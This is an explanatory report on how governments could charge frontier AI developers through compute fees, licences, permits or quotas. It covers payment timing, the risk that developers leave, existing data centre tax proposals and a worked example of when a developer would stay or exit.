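# Fee and licence schedules for frontier AI training

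## What can be charged for, when, and how a developer can leave

A fee on frontier AI training is a payment that a government requires from a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The payment can buy permission to train, or it can grow with the amount of computing the company uses. The government announces a fee schedule in advance, listing the amount due at each date, so that a company can see in its first year what it will owe in its fifth. As of October 2026, no government appears to charge a staged fee of this kind, though economists, lawyers and AI researchers have worked on many parts of such a scheme. The timing of the payments matters as well as their total, because a company that finds a later payment too high can stop paying and leave.

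### Counting a training run

Training is the stage in which a model learns from data. The model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer (the company building it) runs text, images or other material through the network on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the numbers to improve the network's predictions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that takes the most computation. Later adjustments, such as fine-tuning the model for a narrower job, typically took much less when the paper was written. Answering one user's question takes very little, although answering millions of users can take more in total than training did.

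Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step by a computer. A training run is measured by its total operations, and a chip by its speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A 2023 US executive order, which the next president revoked, used both measures. It set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for models and 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

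A government could charge by the FLOP because computing depends on physical hardware. As Sastry and colleagues point out, inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, a large cluster draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes, and whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already bill many customers by the chip-hour. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's speed, with an allowance for time spent below full speed, gives a fair estimate of the operations in a training run.

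A charge based on cloud bills would miss the computing developers do in their own data centres. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on purchased computing could lead large firms to build their own facilities to avoid it. They add that a charge covering internal use would have to be an amount per unit, since there is no sale price to tax. Data centre owners also know far more about how much computing a customer used than about what the customer used it for. Network traffic can help show the purpose, because a cluster that serves users needs a constant internet connection, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

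There is also no agreed rule on which operations count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long pass through general data that produces the base model, and leave out test runs and fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A fee law would have to pick one of these definitions, and some developers would owe money only under the EU's.

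### What the developer pays for

A licence fee buys permission to train above a set threshold, and the developer owes the same amount whether the run uses 10²⁶ FLOP or ten times as many. A compute fee rises with the amount of compute used. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the smaller of those runs would cost $10 million in fees and the larger $100 million. The compute fee therefore affects the size of every run, while the licence fee affects the decision whether to train above the threshold. Once a developer has paid the licence fee, it gives no reason to train less, and may even favour one huge run under a single licence.

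People also use "compute tax" to mean a tax on the equipment itself. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, a critic's blog post, tries to clear up this confusion. A tax on chips and data centres is a tax on capital, so the owner pays it even when the machines are idle. Here, "compute fee" means a charge on the operations performed in training.

With permits, the government caps total computation and sells or hands out rights to portions of it, for example 10²⁵ FLOP per permit. If holders can trade, a developer with a promising model can buy from one whose plans have changed, and bidding sets the price. With a compute fee, the government instead sets the price and finds out afterwards how much training took place.

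The last possibility is access to computing that the government controls. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve" in which public authorities buy most or all of the most advanced chips at market prices, then resell them or lease time on them at a pace the authorities choose, so the charge becomes a rent. Leaving is hard if the reserve is the main source of such chips, which Sastry and colleagues mention as a way to secure participation. They acknowledge that the reserve would require a large initial outlay, that chips would lose value while held in it, and that the officials in charge would have a great deal of power.

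### When the payments fall due

Any of these charges can follow one of several schedules. The invented amounts below are in millions of dollars, and each row adds up to 100 over five years.

| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Front-loaded | 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rising | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Falling | 35 | 25 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
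| Tied to a capability level (reached here in year 4) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 35 |

In the last row, the government announces a rule instead of a list of amounts. The charge is 10 a year until some model passes a stated test, and 35 a year after that. The rule could also tie the charge to an index, such as consumer prices or the regulator's own costs. In either case, the developer knows how the government will calculate the bill but not the amount.

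The schedules have the same total, but they can cost a developer different amounts. A developer can invest money that it does not yet owe, so a late payment costs it less than an early one of the same size. A developer that leaves after two years has paid 85 under the front-loaded schedule and 15 under the rising one.

The schedule would list prices per unit for a compute fee, or the quantity on sale each year for permits. Under a compute fee, the bill would still depend on how much the developer trains. A rising schedule increases over time, while what tax lawyers call a graduated rate increases with the size of the training run, so a law could contain either without the other.

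### What the fee is for

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harm, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. Slowing the technology down is a separate aim. Sastry and colleagues report the argument that safety research, security against theft and society at large may all need time to catch up.

The first aim goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as an example. The factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage the smoke does to the neighbours, and so produces more smoke than someone who had to bear the full cost would. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. The owner then keeps only the production that is worth its full cost, so the tax reduces the smoke without eliminating it, as intended.

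For AI training, the harm might be environmental, as in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which starts from the power and cooling that every FLOP needs. It might also be damage from cyberattacks that a new model makes easier, or a catastrophe, though Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm inherently speculative. Whatever the estimate, a corrective charge should track the harm at each date. The rate should rise if each generation of models is more dangerous than the one before, and fall if defences improve faster than the models do. The charge also has to apply to something the developer can still reduce, and a developer can't reduce a licence fee it has already paid.

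A fee meant to slow training has to be high enough to change developers' plans now, which is a reason to charge steeply early or limit permits tightly. A fee meant to fund supervision should be nearly the opposite, a modest sum charged every year. Congress gave the US standards agency NIST at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million of it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Five developers paying $2 million a year each would cover that $10 million. Frontier training runs often cost tens of millions of dollars when Sastry and colleagues wrote, so few firms would leave over a fee that size. Either a flat fee or one tied to the regulator's costs would work.

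Sharing profits is a reason to collect payments late. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, distinguish the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum an investor needs to make it, from rent, which is anything above that. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, but a tax on rent does not, because the investment was worth making anyway. Nobody knows the size of the rent when a developer enters, and a large front-loaded fee would take the same amount from the firms that go on to fail as from the one that succeeds. Even afterwards, they note, a high return may only be the reward for taking a risk that happened to succeed. Some proposals therefore delay payment until the returns are known. Under a windfall clause, for example, a company promises in advance to share exceptional returns if it ever earns them.

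These aims can conflict. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply cuts an activity shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow the activity. Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 units of 10²⁴. At $100,000 a unit, it goes ahead and pays $10 million. At $1 million a unit, it cuts the run to 40 units and pays $40 million. At $5 million a unit, it cancels the run and the government collects nothing. The last rate succeeds if the aim is to stop the run, but an agency that relies on the fee to pay its inspectors would lose its budget, and might argue in advance for a lower rate. The conflict is milder for a corrective tax, which leaves some activity in place and raises money as a by-product.

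### How a scheme loses its payers or its terms

A developer can respond to a fee without leaving. It can train a smaller model that is still above the threshold, find a method that needs less computation, or raise its prices. Exit means no longer paying the fee at all, and it can take three forms.

The developer may stop frontier training and sell its existing models or build products on another company's. If no rival takes its place, both fee revenue and the danger from new models fall. The developer may instead move training abroad, where the model still gets built but the home government loses the revenue and can see much less of the work. It may also keep its training below the threshold.

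Staying below a compute threshold gets easier as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about a sixteenth of that, roughly 6 × 10²⁴. A developer could then train the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover and owe nothing, unless the government had lowered the threshold. Where only the final pre-training run counts, a developer can also shift work into fine-tuning and stay below the threshold even if total training compute exceeds it.

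A developer will stay in the scheme only if it is at least as well off as it would be under its outside option, which is what it would earn by leaving. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. If a developer expects to make $60 million a year from frontier training before the fee, and $45 million by moving elsewhere, it will pay at most $15 million a year to stay. That limit changes when either figure does, for instance when another country offers cheap electricity. With staged fees, the developer decides again at each payment date whether to stay. Fees it has already paid do not affect that decision, because it cannot recover them by leaving.

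A scheme can also end because the government changes the terms. A plan has time consistency if the government will still want to carry it out when the later dates arrive. Once a developer has sunk money into data centres that it cannot move, the government may be tempted to raise the fee above the announced level, since it can do so without driving the developer out at once. When a large payment late in the schedule comes due and the biggest payer threatens to leave, the government may prefer to waive it. Developers can plan for either change, by investing less if they expect a higher fee or by not taking the announced increases seriously if they expect a waiver.

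Korinek and Lockwood see the same problem with a surprise one-off levy on existing capital. In theory, it is better than a continuing tax on the normal return because investors can't undo investments they have already made. But they judge it impractical because of time consistency and the fear of expropriation. Investors who have seen one surprise levy have little reason to believe it was the last.

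Durability therefore means both how long developers keep paying under a scheme and how long its announced terms stay in force. A government that cancels each increase as it comes due may keep every developer while abandoning its schedule.

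## Fees and permits proposed or adopted for AI so far

Researchers have proposed several charges on AI training, but none has been adopted. Governments have mostly targeted data centres, electricity and sales of AI services, where a meter or an invoice already exists. A tax on a data centre's electricity makes training there more expensive, but it also applies to storing a bank's records, so it doesn't single out frontier models. Few of the research or government documents let a payer calculate what it would owe in year five.

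### Charges on the training run

At a 2023 hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training data. The tax is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) multiplied by the bytes of training data and by a price that depends on the type of data. Models below a threshold are exempt. In their worked example, the tax is $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, the figures they give for ChatGPT. They estimate that this is 200 times the cost of the training run.

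The data tax proposed by Sammet and Wale works much like a compute fee. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. By that rule, a model like the one in the example took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the tax works out at more than $3 billion per 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would owe over $300 billion, which amounts to a ban. Sammet and Wale want governments to keep adjusting both the price and the threshold, but they give no dates or rule for doing so, and a developer reading the proposal in 2023 could not have calculated its tax for 2026.

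Sammet and Wale argue for a fee that rises in proportion to model size. Suppose AGI seems to need a certain number of parameters, and the fee at that size is $1 trillion, which nobody could afford. If someone then finds a way to build it with half as many parameters, a proportional fee would still be $500 billion. A fee that rises along a steep curve, to spare smaller models, might fall by a factor of a million and stop nobody. A proportional fee also removes the reason to split the data into batches, because the fees for the batches add up to the fee for the whole. Anyone who trains an existing model further pays for the data they add. Companies would owe nothing for large models they already had, and Sammet and Wale accept that this would give a firm like OpenAI a strong advantage over later entrants.

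A commenter on Sammet and Wale's post questioned the comparison with carbon taxes. The commenter argued that a constant price per unit makes sense for motorists because a thousand of them do about a thousand times the harm of one. In AI, by contrast, the first company to train a model at a new level of capability creates a large new risk, and the next company to build something similar adds much less. The commenter suggested a levy on any new model with at least 30% of the parameters of the largest current one, in proportion to how far it exceeds that threshold.

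Suppose the largest model has 1 trillion parameters. The threshold is 300 billion, so the developer of a new 500-billion-parameter model pays on the 200 billion above it. Once someone builds a model with 2 trillion, the threshold rises to 600 billion, and the developer of another 500-billion-parameter model owes nothing. As the largest models grow, the charge on any given size falls to zero without a new law, while a company that stays at the frontier keeps paying. The charge therefore fits the harm better than a fixed price does, as long as parameter count tracks capability. Better algorithms weaken that link, and a developer could also save money by waiting for a rival to build a larger model and raise the threshold.

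The same commenter doubted that a tax was the right tool. A price is useful for steering billions of separate polluters, but probably fewer than five firms, or perhaps 20 on a generous count, had a realistic chance of building AGI first. A regulator can require each of 20 firms to ask permission. This objection is strongest if the government only wants to stop dangerous runs, and weaker if it also wants revenue, as the commenter acknowledged.

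Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes requiring developers to buy permits for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would define which runs are high-stakes, cap the computation available for them in each period, and auction tradable permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would set a multiplier on the permits it needs. In a hypothetical example, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

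The multiplier gives developers a reason to spend money on safety, but it also loosens the cap. If every developer earned 0.8, together they could do 25% more computation on the same permits. A regulator would have to issue fewer permits to hold computation steady, and Christoph doesn't discuss that adjustment. He also doesn't say how the cap should change over time. His model is the EU carbon market, where regulators issued too many permits and tightened the supply after the price crashed, so he may expect a similar correction here. He warns that developers may split up their work to stay under the threshold, and proposes random audits with escalating penalties, but he doesn't address developers that move abroad.

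### Quotas on how companies use their computing

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, also aims to slow training, but through quotas. The group, which forecasts AI development, would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at around 5%, so that the risk would be tolerable even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities, and rise to 25% once the publication rules worked.

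This is a rising charge paid in kind. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the safety quota would grow from $500 million to $2.5 billion. The 70% quota costs less than its size suggests, because customers pay for the service. The government collects nothing from either quota, so it would lose no revenue if training stopped.

Another of the group's options would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after it finished training. The rule would allow more capable models as the technology improves. In January 2028 a company could use the best model of April 2027, and in January 2029 the best model of April 2028. The alternative is a fixed ceiling on capability, which the group thinks one country could feasibly impose alone only if the ceiling were fairly high.

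The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its constant percentages would cause most of the delay while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have the delay later, when the risk is greater. It would therefore prefer a limit on estimated risk, for example 1% a month for each company, if the institutions existed to run it. The United States could tighten this limit if China regulated its developers, or relax it if China sped up.

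The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Limits in one country could therefore gain about a year, and the group treats them as short-lived. It also expects companies to use a pause to prepare, for example by generating training data for later. Developers who expected a fee to fall would have the same reason to prepare. In the proposal, the group mentions taxes only in a list of other ways to enforce a limit.

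### Charges on use, with training left out

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose capping the power that companies use for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. They leave out training because they fear that a general cap on development would be unrealistic and harm research. They would give allowances away, forgoing the revenue from selling them. If companies had to buy allowances, they argue, some would relocate, a problem they call "AI leakage".

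A company's free allowance equals its output multiplied by a benchmark and an assistance factor. Output is the amount of computation the company has been doing, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to discourage a company from leaving or lower it as a penalty. With a factor of 1 and a benchmark of one unit of power per unit of computation, a company that does 100 units of computation receives 100 allowances. If its hardware needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20 or bank them for later years.

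Bornstein and Bedi show that a company under this scheme computes less than it otherwise would. In their model, more computation improves performance by ever smaller amounts, and each operation costs *a*. Without the scheme, a company's best choice is (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *k* describes how quickly the gains shrink. With allowances trading at a price *b* per operation, the best choice is (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). If *k* is 1 and *b* equals *a*, computation falls by about 29%. The number of free allowances doesn't affect the best choice, because using an allowance always means giving up the money from selling it.

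That result covers a single year. Over several years the allocation matters, because a company that computes more now gets a larger allowance later, which weakens the price's incentive to compute less. Bornstein and Bedi also expect the benchmark to fall every year, though they give no rate, and conclude that total computation will fall with it. Computation may not fall, because if new chips need 20% less power per operation and the benchmark drops by 20%, every company can compute as much as before.

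*AI Cap-and-Trade* also briefly mentions a deposit that a developer would get back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Like a front-loaded fee, the deposit is paid early, but the developer could still lose it afterwards. The paper does not cover whether a developer that moved abroad would still get its money back.

A tax on tokens, which Korinek and Lockwood, among others, have suggested, is a simpler charge on use. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. A bill from Representative Greg Casar would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure and care work, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax misses training, and that companies could shift work to computing that doesn't pass through a metered service. A tax on equipment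 would cover training, but it would not vary with how the chips are used and would fall on the normal return to investment.

Faivre and Cen treat timing as one of many design choices for a tax. A legislature could phase the tax in gradually, cap what any one company owes, or exempt companies below a threshold. Faivre and Cen warn that such features create all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to relocate or stay just under a cutoff. They do not recommend a particular tax or schedule.

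### Turning computation into a bill

Christoph relies on the chip-hours that cloud providers already record, but the bill can differ several-fold depending on the figure used for a chip's speed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 133.8 trillion operations a second and assumes it reaches half of that. The H100 also has a rating about seven times higher for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of AI training. At half speed, 50 million chip-hours come to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the lower rating and 9 × 10²⁵ on the higher. At the illustrative price of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the bills would be about $1.2 million and $9 million. A fee law would have to specify which rating to use and who may revise it when new chips come out.

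The law would also have to specify whether the fee covers computation used to serve users. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that a typical exchange with a model of half a trillion parameters takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi put OpenAI's volume at 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at that rate would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, or more than 7 × 10²⁶ a year. At the same illustrative price, a year of serving users would cost $73 million in fees, against $10 million for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer charged for both would pay mostly for serving users, so the fee would do little to discourage it from training its next model.

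National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* distinguishes a FLOP tax, which the model provider pays, from a token tax on the provider's billed token cost. Tokens are easier to count but less consistent. An inefficient model can generate far more of them than an advanced one for the same task, so two customers could owe quite different amounts for it.

Sammet and Wale proposed that chip operators log which network ran, who ran it and how much data went through it, and keep the logs for at least a year. Deleting the logging function would count as serious tax evasion. Every model would carry a label stating how much data had been used to train it, so that nobody could build a large model from a series of small, untaxed runs. Another commenter on their post suggested that developers could avoid the tax by training parts of a model separately and then combining them. Sammet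 and Wale doubted that this would work for highly capable systems and asked for evidence. A law could close most of this loophole by adding together runs that feed into one product, if inspectors could trace them.

Charging for only some training also requires someone to judge what the training is for. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee to check how a company uses its computing. But it doesn't expect them to tell safety research from capabilities work, since most research mixes the two, so it wants companies to publish their safety work. A company that used its safety quota to improve its products would then be paying for an advance that all its rivals could copy.

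Many smaller companies train an existing model a little further for their own purposes. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on every kind of training would push these companies towards unmodified models, even where the extra training made the product better. They suggest that a government could avoid some arguments about definitions by taxing all the data-centre activity of any company that markets its product as AI. That would be easy to administer, but it would apply to small companies as well as frontier developers.

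### What legislators have drafted and adopted

In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, released the *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* by the committee's Democratic staff. It would tax data centres' gross receipts (everything they take in before costs) "at a low single-digit rate". The staff expect the burden to fall mainly on hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The tax would not distinguish between training and other work.

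The staff do offer a way to charge for computing that a company does for itself. For the largest operators and customers, the government would estimate the value of a data centre's services by adding a profit margin to the cost of its equipment, power and wages. It would then tax that estimate or the actual receipts, whichever was higher. If a centre's costs came to $80 million and the margin was 15%, its owner would pay tax on at least $92 million, even if the centre had no receipts. This is a cumbersome alternative to the per-unit charge that Faivre and Cen had in mind.

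The staff's relief for older equipment would make a data centre's effective tax rate rise as the company replaced that equipment, without a written schedule of increases. For all but the largest companies, the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024 would be exempt. At a rate of 3%, a centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay an effective rate of 2.4%, a 20% discount. The effective rate would rise to 3% when the company replaced the 2023 equipment, so the company would control the timing of the increase.

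Wyden has since turned the paper into a draft bill. *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the bill's rate is still "to be determined" but would be higher for data centres that hyperscalers use. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10% of gross revenue. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would impose a federal tax on data centres equal to the incentives they had received from state and local governments. Mayer Brown thinks any of these proposals is unlikely to pass on its own but could be included in a larger bill, such as one on highways or the debt limit.

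*Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by Akin, another law firm, rates the removal of existing tax breaks as the easier political target. A narrower proposal by Senator Mark Warner would end one of these breaks, the immediate write-off of investment, for AI data centres, raising an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Like a front-loaded fee, this would make each new data centre more expensive at the start, although the owner would still get the deductions later.

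Other federal drafts use different bases. The Office of Rep. Salinas' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would tax the electricity that data centres consume. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Wyden's Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026) supports Wyden's tax and suggests an energy charge that could change from year to year if household rates fell. Faivre and Cen report that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Companies would hand over the shares all at once, but the shares' value would depend on how each company did afterwards, and shares in a company that failed would be worthless. Tying the payment to later performance avoids the main difficulty with a large cash fee at entry.

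Faivre and Cen see it as an advantage that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority. But a later majority could repeal or cut the tax the same way, so a schedule enacted through reconciliation might not last long.

Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, has gone further than Congress. In June 2026 its Senate proposed a charge on data centres' backup generators. Mountain Media News' *Senate budget proposal keeps data center sales tax exemption, adds new tax* gives the rates as $45 per kilowatt for the dirtiest generators and $35 for the cleanest. Because the charge applied to the capacity a data centre's permit allowed, and the generators rarely run, it was closer to a licence fee than to a compute fee. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget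 Impasse* puts the expected revenue at $582 million in fiscal 2027 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028. The first figure is lower because the charge was to start in January, halfway through Virginia's fiscal year, so the annual amount was about the same.

The Virginia Senate's plan was a compromise. Senate leaders had wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres, but Governor Abigail Spanberger had argued that this would break a promise to the industry. Her objection is an example of the time consistency problem, since companies had presumably built data centres relying on the exemption. Lawmakers then approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen.

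Ohio's approach is the most relevant to exit, although it is an electricity tariff and not a tax. According to Faivre and Cen, large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Regulators wanted to stop speculative projects from leaving other customers with the cost of new power lines. Under an equivalent scheme for AI training, a developer would promise on entry to pay the later instalments whether or not it was still training. Leaving would then save it very little, though some developers would presumably refuse to sign.

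In Wyoming, a legislative committee voted 13 to 1 in November to tax data centres at the higher property rate that factories pay, starting with the 2028 tax year. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026) reports a debate about the bill's size threshold that resembles debates about compute limits. The bill covers centres of at least one acre, and one legislator asked whether companies would put up several buildings just under that size. The senator who had proposed the threshold doubted it, because the two assessment rates differed by only two percentage points and the companies' "game is much bigger than that." He may be right about a difference that small, but a frontier licence costing hundreds of millions of dollars would give companies a much stronger reason to redesign a project to avoid it.

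### Schedules and exit terms on paper

| Proposal or measure | What it charges for | Who pays | Change over time | Terms on exit or avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sammet and Wale | Parameters times training data | Whoever trains the model | Constant adjustment, no dates | Possible international body; rules against splitting runs |
| Christoph | Permits for high-stakes runs | Developers | A cap for each period, no path | Audits and penalties; nothing on moving abroad |
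| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Power for inference | Companies above a set level of FLOP | Benchmark expected to fall, no rate | Free allowances to discourage relocation |
| AI Futures Project | Quotas on use of computing | Frontier developers | Safety share from about 5% to 25%, no dates | US could relax limits if China speeds up |
| Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff | Data centre receipts | Operators | Relief for pre-2024 assets fades | Foreign data centres left open |
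| Clean Cloud Act | Emissions above a cap | Tenants of data centres | Cap falls 11% a year to zero in 2035 | No passing the cost to customers |
| Virginia Senate plan | Permitted generator capacity | Data centres | Fixed rates from January 2027 | Keeps the sales tax exemption |
| Ohio tariff | Contracted electricity | Large data centres | Minimum payment for up to 12 years | Payment due even if use falls |
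| Wyoming bill | Property | Data centres of an acre or more | Higher rate from 2028 | One-acre threshold |

The Clean Cloud Act, which two Democratic senators introduced in April 2025, is the only one of these with a charge that tightens every year towards a fixed end date. The Block's *'Clean Cloud Act' draft bill requires crypto miners to cut emissions* (2025) describes regional emissions caps for data centres of more than 100 kilowatts, with inflation-adjusted fees for exceeding them. If a cap fell each year by 11% of its original level, nine cuts would remove almost all of it (99%) by the end date. If it fell each year by 11% of whatever remained, about a third would be left after nine or ten cuts. A company planning a data centre in 2025 would have needed to know which method applied.

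None of the proposals for training itself has dated steps. The AI Futures Project comes closest with its range for the safety share, but it ties the increase to how well the rules work, so a developer could predict little about its costs beyond their direction. Senate staff have acknowledged that they haven't settled how to treat foreign data centres serving American customers. For data centres in space, they have decided that American customers' payments would be subject to a withholding tax if the operator claimed to be outside the United States. The same tax could in principle cover data centres in other countries, and the staff are considering how far it is needed, given the American lead in infrastructure.

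### The dispute over taxing AI in 2026

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) argues for taxing AI on the grounds that preferential tax rules help pay for the AI boom, that the industry contributes little in return, and that job losses to AI could shrink tax revenue further. His options range from data centre water fees to public ownership. None of his options for data centres, chips, data and AI companies is labelled a tax on training compute, but a tax on cloud computing or computer equipment would cover some training along with much else.

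The libertarian Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* claims that even a low single-digit tax on revenue could push the total tax on some data centres above 100% of their profits. For example, before any other tax, a 3% tax on revenue would take 30% of the profit of an operator that keeps $10 of every $100 it takes in, and 75% of the profit of one that keeps $4. Gallego's 10% tax would take all of the first operator's profit and 2.5 times the second's, unless they could raise their prices.

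How serious this is depends on the rate, which Wyden hasn't set, and on how much of the tax customers end up paying. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff reply in effect that the companies taxed can afford it. The staff expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, with no sign of slowing. That argument is good for the largest companies but weaker for smaller operators with thin margins, which is presumably why the paper exempts small local ones. A compute fee on training would have the same weakness, because a developer would owe it years before the model earned anything.

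Cato also argues from neutrality, the principle that a tax system should treat industries alike. It regards the immediate write-off of investment as the correct treatment for any business, not a favour, and so sees removing it only for data centres as a penalty. But it calls the research credit a subsidy and would abolish it for everyone. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, found that neutrality was a common theme among experts across the political spectrum. The Senate staff respond that data centres don't need incentives to get built.

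Faivre and Cen's case for corrective taxes is a better answer, at least for some charges, because a corrective tax is meant to single out the harmful activity. But their argument supports only a tax that tracks the harm, such as a charge on a data centre's pollution or possibly one on dangerous training runs. It does little to justify a flat percentage of everything a data centre earns, which a government would have to defend as a way to raise money. Gordon and Patel complain that people began debating which tax to use without first asking what lawmakers want the tax to do.

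A tax on computing power has drawn more general objections. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article from May, reports critics' view that the tax could stifle innovation or simply raise costs for businesses that use AI. Supporters hope it would slow runaway automation, but they disagree about whether the goal is to do that, redistribute wealth or pay for social services. If the tax only raised prices, it would still bring in money but would not satisfy supporters who want less automation.

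People on both sides worry about relocation. Representative Ted Lieu, whom Mayer Brown names as the likely chair of a possible House committee on AI, has warned that blocking data centres at home would push them abroad. Bornstein and Bedi gave up the revenue from selling allowances because they also worried about relocation. Neither they nor Lieu gave a figure for how high a charge would have to be before companies left.

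## A developer's choice to stay or leave under flat, front-loaded and rising fees

How high a fee can go before a developer leaves depends partly on when the payments fall due. At each date the developer works out what it would earn from then on if it left, which is its outside option less the cost of moving. It compares that with what it would earn by staying for one more period and paying that period's fee, plus the value of being free to choose again at the next date. In symbols, its position at date *t* is worth

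*V*ₜ = max(*h* − *f*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ − *m*)

where *h* is a period's earnings at home before fees, *f*ₜ is the fee due, *A*ₜ is everything the developer would earn abroad from that date on, and *m* is the cost of moving. After the last period *V* is zero, so the calculation starts at the end and works backwards. Fees already paid appear nowhere in the formula.

### A worked example

In this invented example of how the rule works, a developer can earn 10 a period at home before fees, or 6 a period abroad, for four periods. Being at home is therefore worth 4 a period to it before fees. Moving costs nothing, and the developer values future money as much as present money. The government announces one of three fee schedules, each totalling 12.

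Under the flat schedule (3, 3, 3, 3), the developer keeps 7 a period, more than the 6 it could earn abroad, so it stays throughout. Under the front-loaded schedule (12, 0, 0, 0), it loses 2 in the first period and earns 30 over the other three. Its total of 28 is more than the 24 it could earn abroad, so it enters, and it has no reason to leave afterwards because it owes no more fees. The government collects 12 under either schedule.

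Under the rising schedule (1, 2, 3, 6), the developer stays for three periods and then leaves, because in the last period it would earn 4 after paying the fee of 6 but could earn 6 abroad. The government collects 6, half the total it announced. The developer makes 30, more than under either of the other schedules.

In period three, the developer's freedom to leave later helps the government. The last two payments total 9, but two more periods at home are worth only 8, so a developer that had to commit to both periods would leave at once. Because it can leave later, it pays the 3, keeps 7, and moves abroad for period four. If the government insisted on two-year terms, it would lose that payment.

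A moving cost changes the result. If leaving costs 3, a last period abroad is worth only 3, so the developer prefers to stay, pay the fee of 6 and keep 4. The government then collects all 12. Any moving cost above 2 would keep the developer from leaving.

The table shows how much better off the developer would be staying to the end than leaving immediately, measured at the start of each period, before it pays that period's fee.

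| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Front-loaded | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rising | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| Rising, with a moving cost of 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

A negative figure means the developer will leave before the schedule ends. A large positive figure carries a different risk, because the government could demand almost that much more without losing the developer.

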